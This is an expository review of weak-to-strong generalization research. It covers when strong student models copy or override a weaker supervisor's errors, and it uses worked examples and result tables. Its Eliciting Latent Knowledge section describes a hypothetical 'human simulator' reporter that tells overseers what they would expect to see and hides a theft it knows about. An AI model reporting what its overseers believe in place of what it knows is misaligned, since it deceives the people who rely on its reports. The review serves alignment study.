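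Misfit is a sign of improvement only if the student has better features than the supervisor. When the researchers swapped the two networks, so that the better one acted as supervisor, misfit measured how much accuracy the student had lost. The same thing happened without a swap when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each, because with so little data the smaller network learned better features than the larger one.

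### Regularisation and the order of learning

A student that can represent its supervisor exactly does not have to copy it if training favors some functions over others. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes three mechanisms by which a student can then outperform its supervisor.

In the simplest case, supervisor and student use the same features, and both train by ridge regression, which fits a linear function while penalising large coefficients. A supervisor whose penalty is too small fits some of the noise in its training data, and the student's penalty can then reduce the effect of that noise. With 500 features, 2,000 training examples and a noise variance of 1, the best penalty for the supervisor is 0.25. If the supervisor's penalty is at least that large, a student trained by ordinary ridge regression never outperforms it. If the supervisor's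 penalty is smaller, a student with more examples than features can outperform it by using a small enough penalty. A student with fewer examples than features needs a penalty within a certain range, and under some conditions no penalty lets it outperform the supervisor.

Another mechanism gives the student a penalty that is lighter in a direction identified during pretraining. The benefit grows with the square of that direction's correlation with the truth, so a correlation of 0.9 brings nine times the benefit of 0.3. If the correlation is high, the student can outperform even a supervisor with the best possible penalty.

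In the remaining mechanism, the student combines an easy skill learned from the supervisor with a hard one it already has from pretraining. Moniri and Hassani give the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. The supervisor can teach vocabulary and grammar, which are easy but specific to the task, and the student already knows how to reason. In their model, a student that takes one training step on weak labels learns the easy component and keeps the hard one. Their theorem describes the student's weights and does not show that the student has lower error. They also warn that too much training on the supervisor's labels could erase the hard component.

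Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, trace the student's resistance to the order in which it learns. They study linear models that start from zero and are trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates a model after each example. These models first learn the directions in which the features vary most and learn almost nothing in the others. Wu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the student's error that includes the supervisor's error in full in the directions the student has learned, but multiplies it by 4δ² in the rest, where δ is a number below one half. With δ = 0.1, that factor is 4%.

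The student therefore filters out errors that are spread thinly over many minor directions and copies errors that lie in the main ones. In the example with *x* and *z*, a student that can use both inputs would still be slow to copy the error in *z* if *z* varied much less than *x*. As training continues, the student learns more directions and copies more of the supervisor's error.

Wu and colleagues also identify a loss that filtering cannot prevent. If the supervisor has a blind spot, meaning that it cannot represent some part of the truth that the student could, the student will not learn that part from the supervisor's labels, however many it sees. Their guarantee that the student beats its supervisor assumes that both models can represent the whole task, which rules out blind spots, and that the task involves only a few of the main directions. The guarantee therefore covers supervisors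 with noise in what they have learned, but not supervisors that lack a concept, such as a small language model that cannot represent sarcasm. A student that had learned the concept in pretraining might still keep it, but these students have no such pretraining.

### The part of the error that reaches the student

Li and Cai put several of these results into one formula. They treat the student's training as a fixed linear operation *T*, which takes a set of labels and returns the student's predictions. Ridge regression on frozen features is one example, as long as the penalty does not depend on the labels. If the supervisor predicts the truth *f* plus an error *e*, the student predicts:

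*T*(*f* + *e*) = *Tf* + *Te*

Here *Tf* is what the student would have learned from true labels, and *Te* is the part of the supervisor's error that it inherits. Suppose that *T* picks the closest function in the linear space that the student can represent, and let *A* be the student's error after training on true labels. Then:

student's error = *A* + |*Te*|²

gain over the supervisor = |*e* − *Te*|² − *A*

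The student beats its supervisor only if it filters out more error than it would have made with perfect labels. If *A* is zero, the gain equals the misfit.

The same student can therefore do much better with some supervisors than with others that are equally accurate. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 if the larger part of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent, but 6, worse than the supervisors', if it lies inside.

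Without true labels, it may be impossible to tell whether the student has improved. Li and Cai construct a case in which the inputs, the supervisor's predictions and the student's predictions are all compatible with two different truths. The student's squared error is 1 higher than the supervisor's under one truth and 3 lower under the other. The student drops the same component of the labels in both cases, but in the first case that component was part of the truth. Disagreement with the supervisor shows that the student has filtered something out, but some true labels are needed to tell whether it was error.

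### How well language models meet the assumptions

The misfit theorem applies most naturally when researchers freeze a pretrained network and train only a linear layer on top, because linear functions form a convex set. Finetuning, however, usually updates the whole network. Moniri and Hassani note that Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains from full finetuning than from training a linear layer alone. This is hard to explain only by what the student cannot represent, since full finetuning gives the student more freedom to fit the supervisor's errors. One possible answer is that the extra freedom also brings the student closer to the truth, which in Li and Cai's terms means a smaller *A*.

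Linear theories may still be a fair approximation. Moniri and Hassani, as well as Wu and colleagues, cite evidence that finetuning often changes a large language model's features so little that it behaves like regression on fixed features. But Li and Cai's formula, for example, does not hold when finetuning is nonlinear.

A large language model can also very probably reproduce a much smaller model's outputs closely if it trains for long enough. By the misfit theorem, a student that did this would barely improve on its supervisor. So if large students resist errors because the errors are hard to fit, the difficulty must come mostly from training, such as its length, its penalties and the order in which the student learns patterns, rather than from a limit on what the student can represent.

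Average-case robustness is a more plausible assumption. A pretrained language model will usually treat paraphrases alike, although finetuning on wrong labels could weaken this. Expansion depends more on the supervisor. If a supervisor makes scattered mistakes, most of them will have correctly labelled neighbours. If it mislabels every sarcastic review, most paraphrases of a sarcastic review will have the same wrong label, because they will mostly be sarcastic too. Expansion would then be low, and the labels would give the student little reason to override the error.

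The misfit theorem's guarantee also does not apply directly to classification, where some of the student's disagreements with its supervisor are new mistakes.

### Hard to fit or already known

When pretraining supplies the features, the two explanations overlap considerably. The misfit theorem assumes that the truth is among the functions the student can learn. For a linear layer on a frozen network, this means that a linear probe trained on true labels could find the right answer. Burns and colleagues used this test to judge whether a model already represented the answer. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* makes the same connection in a footnote, suggesting that the supervisors with the largest misfit best elicit what the student knows.

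The explanations do differ in some cases. The ridge-regression student can remove some of its supervisor's error through its penalty alone, with no prior knowledge from pretraining and no better features than the supervisor has. Conversely, a student can copy an error even though it can represent the right answer, like the student that can use both *x* and *z*. The same may be true of the finetuned language models that gave wrong answers while a probe could still read the right ones, if the supervisor's errors were also easy for them to fit.

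The reward-modelling experiment is evidence against this view, because extra training on chat text raised PGR while the supervisor's errors stayed the same. A defender of the view can reply that the extra training changed the student's features, and so changed which errors were hard to fit. That may be true, but unless somebody measures difficulty separately from copying, the only evidence that an error was hard to fit is that the student did not fit it, which makes the explanation difficult to refute.

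A cleaner test changes only which inputs the supervisor gets wrong, keeping the student, the task and the supervisor's error rate fixed. If the student then copies a different share of the errors, its prior knowledge of the task cannot be the whole explanation, because that knowledge was the same in both runs.

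## The view that imitation is the default and resistance will not last

Sceptics accept that students beat their supervisors in experiments, but expect the advantage to shrink as students become more capable and see more weak labels. Naive finetuning rewards a student only for predicting its supervisor, including its supervisor's errors. On this view, a student that overrides an error has not yet learned to copy it.

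### The infinite-data argument

Suppose the supervisor gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.8, and the student gives it a probability of *q*. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is then:

loss = −0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*)

A student that knows better and sets *q* to 0.1 has a loss of about 1.86. The loss is lowest, at about 0.50, when *q* is 0.8, the supervisor's figure. Matching the supervisor gives the lowest loss on every input, so a student that minimised the loss over all possible inputs would reproduce its supervisor and have a PGR of 0. Knowing the truth would lower the student's loss only where it helped the student predict the supervisor.

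Burns and colleagues accept this argument for unlimited data. They trained their own students on limited data, for only one epoch (a pass through the training set) in reward modelling, two in the language tasks and five in chess. They note that a student can begin to copy errors during its first epoch, and they measured a resulting decline in performance on some tasks.

The argument holds only if the student can represent the supervisor's function, training finds that function, and the student can predict the supervisor's errors from the input. If 30% of labels were flipped at random, the most likely label for every input would still be the true one, however many labels the student saw. A trained supervisor, by contrast, is a fixed function of its input, so it makes the same mistake each time it sees the same example. Human supervisors probably make both kinds of error, since slips of attention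 are close to random and misconceptions are systematic.

Theory supports part of the sceptics' case. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student with abundant data beats its supervisor early in training, while its training loss is still large. If training stops at the right time, the student fits all the correctly labelled training examples. Longer training can lead to a solution that performs poorly on new inputs, even though better solutions exist. But the paper also finds that early stopping is not always necessary with a finite training set. When data are scarce, a student that fits every weak label, including the wrong ones, can have either a low or a high error on new inputs. A student can therefore fit wrong labels without learning the supervisor's rule, unless the training data cover the whole range of inputs.

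*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* partly counters this view. It shows that, in its model, more weakly labelled examples can help a student beat its supervisor rather than imitate it better, even without extra student capacity, heavier regularisation or early stopping.

### The human simulator

A related argument concerns students that know more than their supervisor and can also predict what the supervisor will say. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions. To do this well, it has to represent what is happening in the vault, including any tampering with the camera. Another part, the reporter, learns from human answers how to use the predictor's internal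 information to answer questions.

The reporter could learn to be a direct translator, which puts what the predictor represents into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

Suppose people watch 1,000 videos and label whether the diamond is still there. They are right about 990. In the other 10, a thief has taken the diamond and altered the camera image, so people wrongly answer "yes". The predictor represents the theft in all 10 cases, so the direct translator answers "no" and matches only 990 labels, while the human simulator answers "yes" and matches all 1,000. Training that rewards matching labels therefore favours the human simulator.

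Without the 10 misleading videos, both reporters would match every label, so the reporter that training produced would depend on which kind of solution the process tends to find.

Christiano and colleagues give reasons why this tendency, too, might favour the simulator. A predictor that forecasts human behaviour already contains a model of people, which the reporter could reuse. Translation may also be complicated if the predictor represents the world very differently from the way people do. They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A translator would have to store the full pattern of cells behind every object that people recognise, while a simulator would only have to store how people expect those objects to behave, so the simulator could be simpler if the objects are large enough.

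In weak-to-strong training, the simulator corresponds to a student that copies its supervisor's errors, and the translator to one that overrides them. The argument also explains how a student could give a wrong answer even when a probe can recover the right one from its activations.

However, the argument shows that this failure is possible, without showing that it is likely. Christiano and colleagues wanted training methods that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected any method with a plausible way to fail. They also thought that wrong labels might be easier to deal with than a training process that favours the simulator. If training initially favours the translator, it can tolerate some errors. They estimated that if 10,000 examples are enough to learn an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be acceptable.

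To get error rates that low, they suggest penalising only answers that people confidently judge worse than an alternative, training an AI critic to point out possible mistakes, and rechecking the few labels that most influence the reporter. These remedies rely on people getting nearly all of the remaining labels right. In weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor often mislabels tens of percent of inputs, and students still override many of its errors. Current students thus tolerate far more errors than this estimate suggests, perhaps because they are poor at simulating their supervisors.

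### Two reasons the experiments may be too optimistic

Burns and colleagues concede this last point. Their students had learned during pretraining to predict text, but nobody had trained them to predict the outputs of small language models. A future model trained on human writing will have a lot of practice at predicting people. Burns and colleagues call this difference imitation saliency and warn that it may inflate their results.

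"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" conjectures that, of two students equally good at a task, the one better at imitating its supervisor will generalise worse under naive finetuning. In an extreme test, where the prompt included the weak label and the student only had to repeat it, almost no weak-to-strong gain remained.

The other difference is pretraining leakage, meaning that the students had probably seen human answers to similar questions during pretraining. A superhuman model might instead acquire abilities through reinforcement learning, where it learns from rewards, or through other training that includes no expert answers.

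To address leakage, Burns and colleagues ran the image experiment in which AlexNet, with 56.6% accuracy, supervised two stronger vision models. Those models came from DINO, a pretraining method that learns from images without class labels. The researchers froze the DINO models and trained a linear classifier on top of each, using 40,000 images labelled by AlexNet. They tested the results on 10,000 other images:

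| DINO model | Student accuracy | Ceiling | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 points |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 points |

Both students beat AlexNet even though they had seen no class labels in pretraining, so leakage cannot explain their gains.

The experiment does not resolve the concern about imitation saliency. DINO's pretraining did not teach the students what mistakes AlexNet makes, and a linear classifier on frozen features has limited freedom to copy them. The students also saw only about 40 images for each of the 1,000 classes, which is far from unlimited data. A sceptic could accept the result and still expect a more flexible student with more labels to copy AlexNet.

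### A Bayesian analysis

A LessWrong post from November 2025, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, discusses when a student should be able to copy its supervisor. It compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. If the reader considers only grammatical sentences, and the typos are mostly ungrammatical, the reader will learn roughly what a corrected textbook would have taught. This example illustrates the hard-to-fit view. According to the post, this protection must fail when the student is strong enough and the supervisor weak enough, because the student will then be able to model the typos as well.

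According to the post, a student stronger than its supervisor may still be unable to emulate its supervisor. Even if the student has a counterpart to every hypothesis the supervisor has, the supervisor's labels may come from a mixture of hypotheses, and the student may have no single hypothesis that matches the mixture. The post compares this to emulating an old games console, which takes a much more powerful computer than the console itself. Students would then resist errors only when they are strong enough to know better than the supervisor but not strong enough to emulate it.

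The post illustrates the point with a supervisor that is undecided between "always heads" and "always tails". Sampling its predictions one at a time gives a mixed sequence that neither hypothesis fits. A commenter objected that such a supervisor would only ever produce all heads or all tails, so it was unfair to expect the student to learn a 50–50 mixture. The post's author agreed that the example was poorly chosen and offered another, in which 90% of a supervisor's outputs are aligned (they follow its developers' intentions) and 10% are misaligned. A student with only an "aligned" and a "misaligned" hypothesis will settle on "aligned", because it fits the data better.

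The student's conclusion depends heavily on which hypotheses it has available, as an invented example shows. Suppose the aligned hypothesis predicts that 99% of outputs will be aligned, and the misaligned hypothesis predicts 1%. After 90 aligned outputs and 10 misaligned ones, the data strongly favour the aligned hypothesis over the misaligned one. But if the student also has a hypothesis that predicts 90% aligned outputs, the same data favour it over the aligned hypothesis by about 1.9 million to 1.

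This example fits the classification experiments poorly. A student that had learned the 90–10 mixture would reproduce the misaligned outputs if it sampled its answers. But if it always gave its most likely answer, as a classifier does, it would give the aligned one every time and outperform its supervisor. To copy errors in classification, a student has to learn which inputs the supervisor gets wrong. The author also conceded that the analysis probably understates the role of gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks.

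Two other arguments in the LessWrong post apply more directly to language models. The first is that students that succeed by returning to behaviour from pretraining should perform only about as well as the best of that behaviour, which in many fields means top human performance. Doing better would have to rely on something else, such as how the network's architecture generalises. The second is that if GPT-4's pretraining data had contained a lot of text from its finetuned GPT-2 supervisor, imitating that supervisor might have been easy for GPT-4. Imitation saliency could thus become a problem for AI supervisors as well as human ones.

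### Limiting the supervisor's influence

As a solution, the post proposes treating weak labels as weaker evidence than real observations. Ordinary Bayesian updating treats a label as an established fact. The post instead recommends virtual evidence, which only shifts the odds. If a label doubled the odds, for example, 2 to 1 would become 4 to 1, raising the probability from 67% to 80%. The shift could be larger for labels that the supervisor is more likely to get right.

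Softer updates alone would only delay imitation. If the odds favour the truth by 100 to 1 and each misleading label halves them, seven labels are enough to reverse them. The post therefore also limits the total influence of all the labels. If the first misleading label halved the odds and each later one had half the effect of the one before, measured on a logarithmic scale, infinitely many could divide the odds by no more than 4, so odds of 100 to 1 would never fall below 25 to 1.

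The same limit would restrict how much a student could learn from its supervisor's correct labels, and the post does not explain how to choose the limit. Its author says that the formal details are rushed and that the proposal offers no additional hope for superhuman performance.

Burns and colleagues had little success with related experiments. They trained students only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but not at around 70% to 80%. Stronger regularisation did not significantly improve results either, though they suggest it could matter more for students that are better at imitation. Neither approach puts a fixed limit on the labels' total influence, so these experiments do not test the proposal directly.

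### Predictions of the imitation view

An experimenter can keep training a student on fresh weak labels for as long as there are new inputs for the supervisor to label. The imitation view predicts that, with this training, a sufficiently capable student's error-copying rate will keep rising until agreement approaches 100% and PGR approaches zero. Copying should stop short of that point if the student cannot represent some of the errors. In the pretraining theory of Yao and colleagues, accuracy also levels off.

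A rise in copying would not by itself confirm the imitation view, because Wu and colleagues also expect students to learn more of the supervisor's errors as training continues, and the Bayesian version of the salience view also predicts eventual imitation. A plateau would not refute the imitation view either, because its defenders could always say that the student needed more data or capacity.

Varying the student's size gives a more practical test. If the imitation view is right and larger students are better at predicting their supervisor, they should copy more of its errors, given enough data. Li and Cai cite earlier findings that a student inherits the error components it can represent, which would support this prediction if larger students can represent more of them. If the salience view is right, larger students should copy fewer errors, because they have learned more of the right answers.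 Burns and colleagues found that larger students did copy fewer, which counts against the imitation view for the models and amounts of data they tested.

The imitation view's most distinctive prediction is that, of two students equally good at a task, the one whose pretraining data included many of the supervisor's outputs will copy more of the supervisor's errors. The salience view gives no reason to expect a difference, since both students know the task equally well. The hard-to-fit view could explain a difference afterwards, on the assumption that familiarity had made the errors easier to fit, but it does not predict one unless somebody measures that ease separately.

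## Which errors students copy, and whether larger students copy fewer

An experimenter can test the three views by changing which labels are wrong while keeping the student and the error rate fixed, or by training a larger student on the same labels.

| View | Same error rate, different errors | Same labels, larger student |
|---|---|---|
| The student already knows the answer | It copies least where the labels contradict what it knows most firmly | It copies fewer errors, because it knows more answers |
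| The errors are hard to fit | It copies errors that follow a simple pattern and overrides scattered ones | Unclear: it can fit more errors, but the right answers may also be easier for it to fit |
| Imitation is the default | It copies whatever errors it can predict from the input | It copies more errors, given enough data |

The lower two rows list nearly the same prediction about different errors, so changing the errors mainly tests the salience view. Changing the student's size tests the salience view against the imitation view.

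### Errors the student can reproduce and errors it cannot predict

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues describe an experiment with linear probes on SciQ, a dataset of simple science questions. They took the internal activations of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and trained each weak supervisor on only the first *k* of them, using 10,000 questions with true labels. The student was a probe that could use more of the activations, and it trained on the supervisor's hard labels for the other 13,000 questions.

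This student can reproduce its supervisor exactly by giving the extra numbers a weight of zero. It barely improved on its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it was repeating errors. Agreement was still below 100%, which the researchers attributed to limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

They then replaced the supervisor's labels with true labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. The student was now much more accurate than its labels. If 30% of labels are flipped at random, the chance that most of 100 similar questions have the wrong label is less than 1 in 10,000.

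The student's features and the error rate were the same in both cases, so what the student could represent about science cannot explain the difference. The result fits the hard-to-fit view. It also fits the imitation view, because a student cannot imitate errors it cannot predict. Random flips are an extreme case, though, because few real supervisors make errors unrelated to the input.

Another version combined the two kinds of error. The researchers took labels from a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers and flipped some of the labels at random. A student with access to all the numbers ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so it had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

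Filtering out random label errors can make a student look better than it is. Suppose the original supervisor is right 80% of the time and a random 20% of its labels are then flipped, so that 68% of the labels are right. A student that filters out the flips gets back to 80%. If the ceiling is 90%, its PGR measured against the noisy labels is 0.55, even though it has copied all of the supervisor's systematic errors. A supervisor whose own errors are partly random can therefore produce a substantial PGR even if the student copies all of its systematic ones.

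When Burns and colleagues added random noise to ordinary weak labels, the labels became harder for students to reproduce, especially early in training, but the students ended up no more accurate.

### Six sets of labels with the same accuracy

To see whether error structure also matters when the whole model is finetuned, the researchers made several sets of labels for each language dataset. One set came from a real weak supervisor. For the others, they started from the true labels and flipped just enough of them to match that supervisor's error rate:

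| Label set | Inputs with wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Those that a small finetuned model gets wrong |
| Random | A random selection |
| Longest prompt | The longest inputs, counted in characters |
| Shortest prompt | The shortest inputs |
| Ceiling model unconfident | Those on which the ceiling model is least sure of its answer |
| Ceiling model confidently correct | Those that the ceiling model gets right with the most confidence |

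Students' results varied widely between these sets of labels, although every set was equally accurate. Students did not learn the random flips at all, but they learned flips on the longest prompts much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues conclude that students generalise better when the errors are harder to imitate.

The result for long prompts fits poorly with the salience view. To reproduce these labels, a student has to work out the right answer, notice that the prompt is long, and give the opposite answer. A student that knows the subject better can do this more accurately, so knowing the right answer doesn't protect it from copying the error.

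The label set made by flipping the ceiling model's most confident correct answers contradicts the student's knowledge most directly. The ceiling model's confidence is a reasonable guide to what the student could know, since both start from the same pretrained model. If firm knowledge protected students from wrong labels, they should resist these errors more than any others.

The hard-to-fit view predicts the opposite. A model that is sure of its answer to a question will usually be sure of its answers to paraphrases of it, so most of a mislabelled input's neighbours are mislabelled too. Under the expansion theory, this leaves few correctly labelled neighbours to correct the student. The student can also reproduce the labels with a fairly simple rule, giving its own answer when unsure and the opposite when sure.

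Burns and colleagues plotted the results for this set but did not discuss them separately from the others. Heavy copying on it would not quite refute the salience view, because such labels can mislead a student about what the task is. Suppose that a student leans towards the right answer on every input, giving it a probability of 0.99 on 30% of inputs and 0.7 on the rest. It has to decide whether the labels mean what it thinks they mean or the reverse, with "correct" standing for "incorrect". A label that matches its answer on a 0.7 input favours the normal reading by 0.7 to 0.3, or 0.85 on a logarithmic scale. A label that contradicts it on a 0.99 input favours the reversed reading by 99 to 1, or 4.60. If all the wrong labels fall on the confident inputs, the average evidence per example is:

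0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 4.60 = −0.79

The labels are right 70% of the time, and the student still infers that they are reversed. Spreading the same number of flips at random would give an average of +0.79. So even on the salience view, a few wrong labels on the clearest examples could do more harm than many on doubtful ones. Finetuning does not weigh evidence exactly this way, but the example shows that this set changes both how strongly the labels contradict the student and how well they identify the task.

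In the set with flips on the least confident inputs, some of the flipped labels will match the ceiling model's own mistakes. A student that repeats one of these errors may be giving the answer it would have given anyway.

### What equal accuracy leaves open

In their linear theory, Li and Cai also work out how much students can differ when their supervisors are equally accurate. If a student would have squared error *A* after training on true labels, and its supervisor has squared error *E*, then training on the supervisor's labels can give the student any error from *A* to *A* + *E*, provided there is enough room both inside and outside the space the student can represent.

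A less accurate supervisor can therefore be the better choice. Suppose that *A* is zero and that one supervisor has an error of 3, all of which the student can represent. Another has an error of 5, of which the student can represent only 1. The student ends up with an error of 3 under the more accurate supervisor and 1 under the less accurate one. Several supervisors are usually combined by giving more weight to those with smaller errors, and Li and Cai show that this can leave almost no weight on the one that the student should rely on most.

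*Trust Functions* (2026), a paper on deciding which weak labels to trust, adds that errors do far more damage when inputs differ from those the supervisor was trained on, because the supervisor can then be confidently wrong. The six label sets do not test this, since their training and test inputs come from the same datasets.

### Writing the weak label into the prompt

In the most extreme of these experiments, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial. To every prompt they added a sentence stating that the speaker thought the answer was correct, or incorrect, depending on the weak label, and asking what the model thought. The student could now match its supervisor perfectly by reading off the opinion. These were the average PGRs:

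| Training method | Original tasks | Weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

If the supervisor were right 70% of the time and the ceiling were 90%, a student with a PGR of 0.2 would get 400 more answers right than the supervisor in every 10,000, and a student with a PGR of 0.002 would get 4 more.

The confidence loss helped on several tasks. On average, though, its result was not clearly different from zero.

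The questions, the weak labels and the student's pretraining were unchanged, so the student still had whatever knowledge had let it override errors before, but it stopped overriding them once they were easy to predict. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that knowing the answer is enough for a student to override errors. A defender of the salience view could say that the added sentence made repeating the stated opinion more salient than answering the question. That may well be right, but the defender would then be conceding the sceptics' main point, that a student will copy its supervisor's opinions when they are highly salient to it.

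The test does not show how much a student would copy if it had to infer the supervisor's opinion. A person's misconceptions are not normally supplied with each question, and even a model that is good at predicting people will predict them imperfectly. Future students' results will probably fall between the two columns of the table.

### Agreement by student size

Burns and colleagues were surprised to find that, on the language tasks, larger students agreed with their supervisor less often than smaller students did, the reverse of what the imitation view predicts. The decline in agreement was especially strong on inputs the supervisor got wrong, so it did not come mainly from larger students rejecting correct labels. It also appeared when the researchers measured cross-entropy, which accounts for the student's confidence, instead of counting matching answers.

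In chess and reward modelling too, larger students agreed less with their supervisors, even though all the students were trained to match the weak labels and the larger ones had more capacity to do so. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited finetuning data. They point to related findings in distillation, where a model trained on another's predictions often fails to match them closely despite having the capacity.

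*Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), a smaller follow-up, found a much weaker trend. Under naive finetuning, students' agreement with their supervisor fell only from 0.90 to 0.87 as the students grew. The paper interprets this as continued imitation, including of errors. However, error copying may have fallen more than overall agreement did. If the supervisor were right on 80% of inputs and the whole drop came from the other 20%, the error-copying rate would have fallen by 15 percentage points.

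Larger students can also repeat fewer errors simply because larger models make fewer errors of any kind. The important measure is the share of errors that the student repeats although it could have avoided them, and this share can rise while the total number of repeated errors falls. In the invented example below, the supervisor is right on 70% of inputs, and every student and ceiling model answers 95% of those inputs correctly. Each student also repeats every supervisor error that its ceiling model makes.

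| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling accuracy | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Supervisor errors that the ceiling model also makes | 55% | 22% |
| Supervisor errors that the student repeats | 65% | 50% |
| Avoidable errors that the student repeats | 22% | 36% |
| PGR | 0.70 | 0.58 |

The larger student repeats fewer errors, as in the experiments, but it copies a larger share of those it could have avoided. PGR helps to detect this, because it compares each student with its own ceiling. In the example it falls as the student grows. The three tasks differ on exactly this point:

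| Task | Agreement as students grow | PGR as students grow |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Falls | Rises |
| Reward modelling | Falls | Roughly constant |
| Chess | Falls | Falls |

On the language tasks, larger students probably got better at overriding errors they could avoid. The evidence from reward modelling is weaker, and in chess the fall in agreement must have another explanation.

### Why a chess student can disagree without being right

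A chess student that rejects a wrong move may simply choose another wrong one. Suppose that a supervisor finds the best move in 30% of puzzles and trains two students:

| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's correct moves that the student repeats | 90% | 85% |
| Supervisor's wrong moves that the student repeats | 50% | 30% |
| Supervisor's wrong moves that the student corrects | 10% | 15% |
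| Agreement | 62% | 46.5% |
| Accuracy | 34% | 36% |
| Ceiling accuracy | 45% | 65% |
| PGR | 0.27 | 0.17 |

These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern Burns and colleagues found. The larger student repeats far fewer wrong moves but usually makes different wrong moves instead. Its accuracy hardly rises even though its ceiling rises a lot.

In some cases, students finetuned on the labels of a much weaker supervisor solved fewer chess puzzles than the same models had solved zero-shot, meaning without any finetuning. Models can attempt the puzzles zero-shot because GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, written as lists of moves, from players with an Elo rating of at least 1800. A model pretrained on such games can attempt a puzzle by continuing the list of moves, and larger models did this more accurately. The students that got worse after finetuning must have lost some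 correct moves that they could previously find.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that wrong labels may not be the only thing that harms students. The researchers finetuned models only on easy puzzles, with correct answers. These models improved overall and often beat zero-shot on puzzles well above the difficulty they had trained on, up to a rating of 1500 or higher. On the hardest puzzles, rated 2000 or more, they did about as well as zero-shot or slightly worse. Training on easy puzzles can therefore reduce a model's skill on hard ones even when every label is right. A weak chess supervisor is presumably most reliable on easy puzzles, so its students may be harmed by the narrow range of its correct labels as well as by its mistakes.

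The size of the gap between supervisor and student also mattered. Where the gap was large, Burns and colleagues got better results by training a chain of models, a method called bootstrapping. The weak supervisor labelled puzzles for a slightly larger model, which then labelled new puzzles for a larger one, and so on through two intermediate sizes. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student, whereas it had levelled off under direct supervision. The largest students could evidently play better than they did after learning directly from the weakest supervisor. Bootstrapping brought only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling, where larger gaps had not lowered PGR.

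### Supervisors that resemble their students

If students mostly add their own knowledge to what they learn from the labels, they should gain more from a supervisor whose knowledge differs from theirs. Goel and colleagues tested this on 15 language tasks with open models, pairing each of four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of three students of 7 to 9 billion, for 12 pairs in total. Before the weak-to-strong training, they measured the chance-adjusted agreement between each supervisor's answers and the student's. They then trained the students with the confidence loss and measured each student's accuracy gain over its own starting point, rather than over the supervisor as in PGR.

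Students gained more where they had been less similar to their supervisor. The correlation was −0.85, so similarity accounted for about 72% of the variation in gains. Much of this correlation came from differences in accuracy, because a student that starts far behind its supervisor has more to gain. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, which corresponds to about 12% of the remaining variation.

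Similarity also varied mostly between tasks, and little between pairs of models on the same task. Some other property of a task could therefore produce both low similarity and large gains. Goel and colleagues note that showing a causal effect would require a way to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable, which nobody has yet. They also dropped several weaker supervisors after finding that these supervisors' labels sometimes made students worse, so the result applies mainly to supervisors that are initially more accurate than their students.

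The average accuracies show how much each side contributed:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before weak-to-strong training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after weak-to-strong training | 82.5% |
| Ceiling model | 86.3% |
| Share of inputs that the supervisor or the ceiling model gets right | 89.2% |

The value in the last row is higher than the ceiling because the supervisor is right on some inputs that the ceiling model gets wrong. A student that answered correctly whenever either model did would reach that value.

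Similar models share many mistakes anyway, so a link between similarity and smaller gains does not mean that students copy more from supervisors that resemble them. Evidence of copying comes from avoidable errors, which are supervisor errors that the ceiling model does not make. The students repeated about 28% of these on test inputs and about 44% on the inputs they had trained on, so some of the copying is tied to particular training examples and does not carry over to new ones.

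Even the 28% overstates the copying somewhat, because a student will by chance miss some questions that its ceiling model gets right. When the researchers finetuned a model on one random half of the true labels instead of the other, about 10% of its answers changed.

The results for individual pairs also allow a rough test of the imitation view. If students find models from their own family easier to predict, they should override fewer of those models' errors. This is the share of avoidable errors that each student overrode on test inputs:

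| Student | Supervisor from the same family | Other supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.0% | 67.9–71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.3% | 71.1–77.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.4% | 69.0–72.3% |

Students show no sign of copying more errors from supervisors in their own model family. This is weak evidence, because a model is not necessarily easy for others in its family to predict, and the confidence loss may have suppressed a difference that naive finetuning would show. The three students are also too close in size to show how scale affects copying.

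### The missing test

The most direct test of the salience view would be to record the student's answers before finetuning, then split the supervisor's errors by whether the student had answered those inputs correctly. None of these experiments does this, and the test appears to be missing from the literature. The split by Goel and colleagues comes closest, but it uses the ceiling model, which was 11 points more accurate than the untrained student. Some of the errors it counts as avoidable must therefore be on inputs the student originally got wrong.

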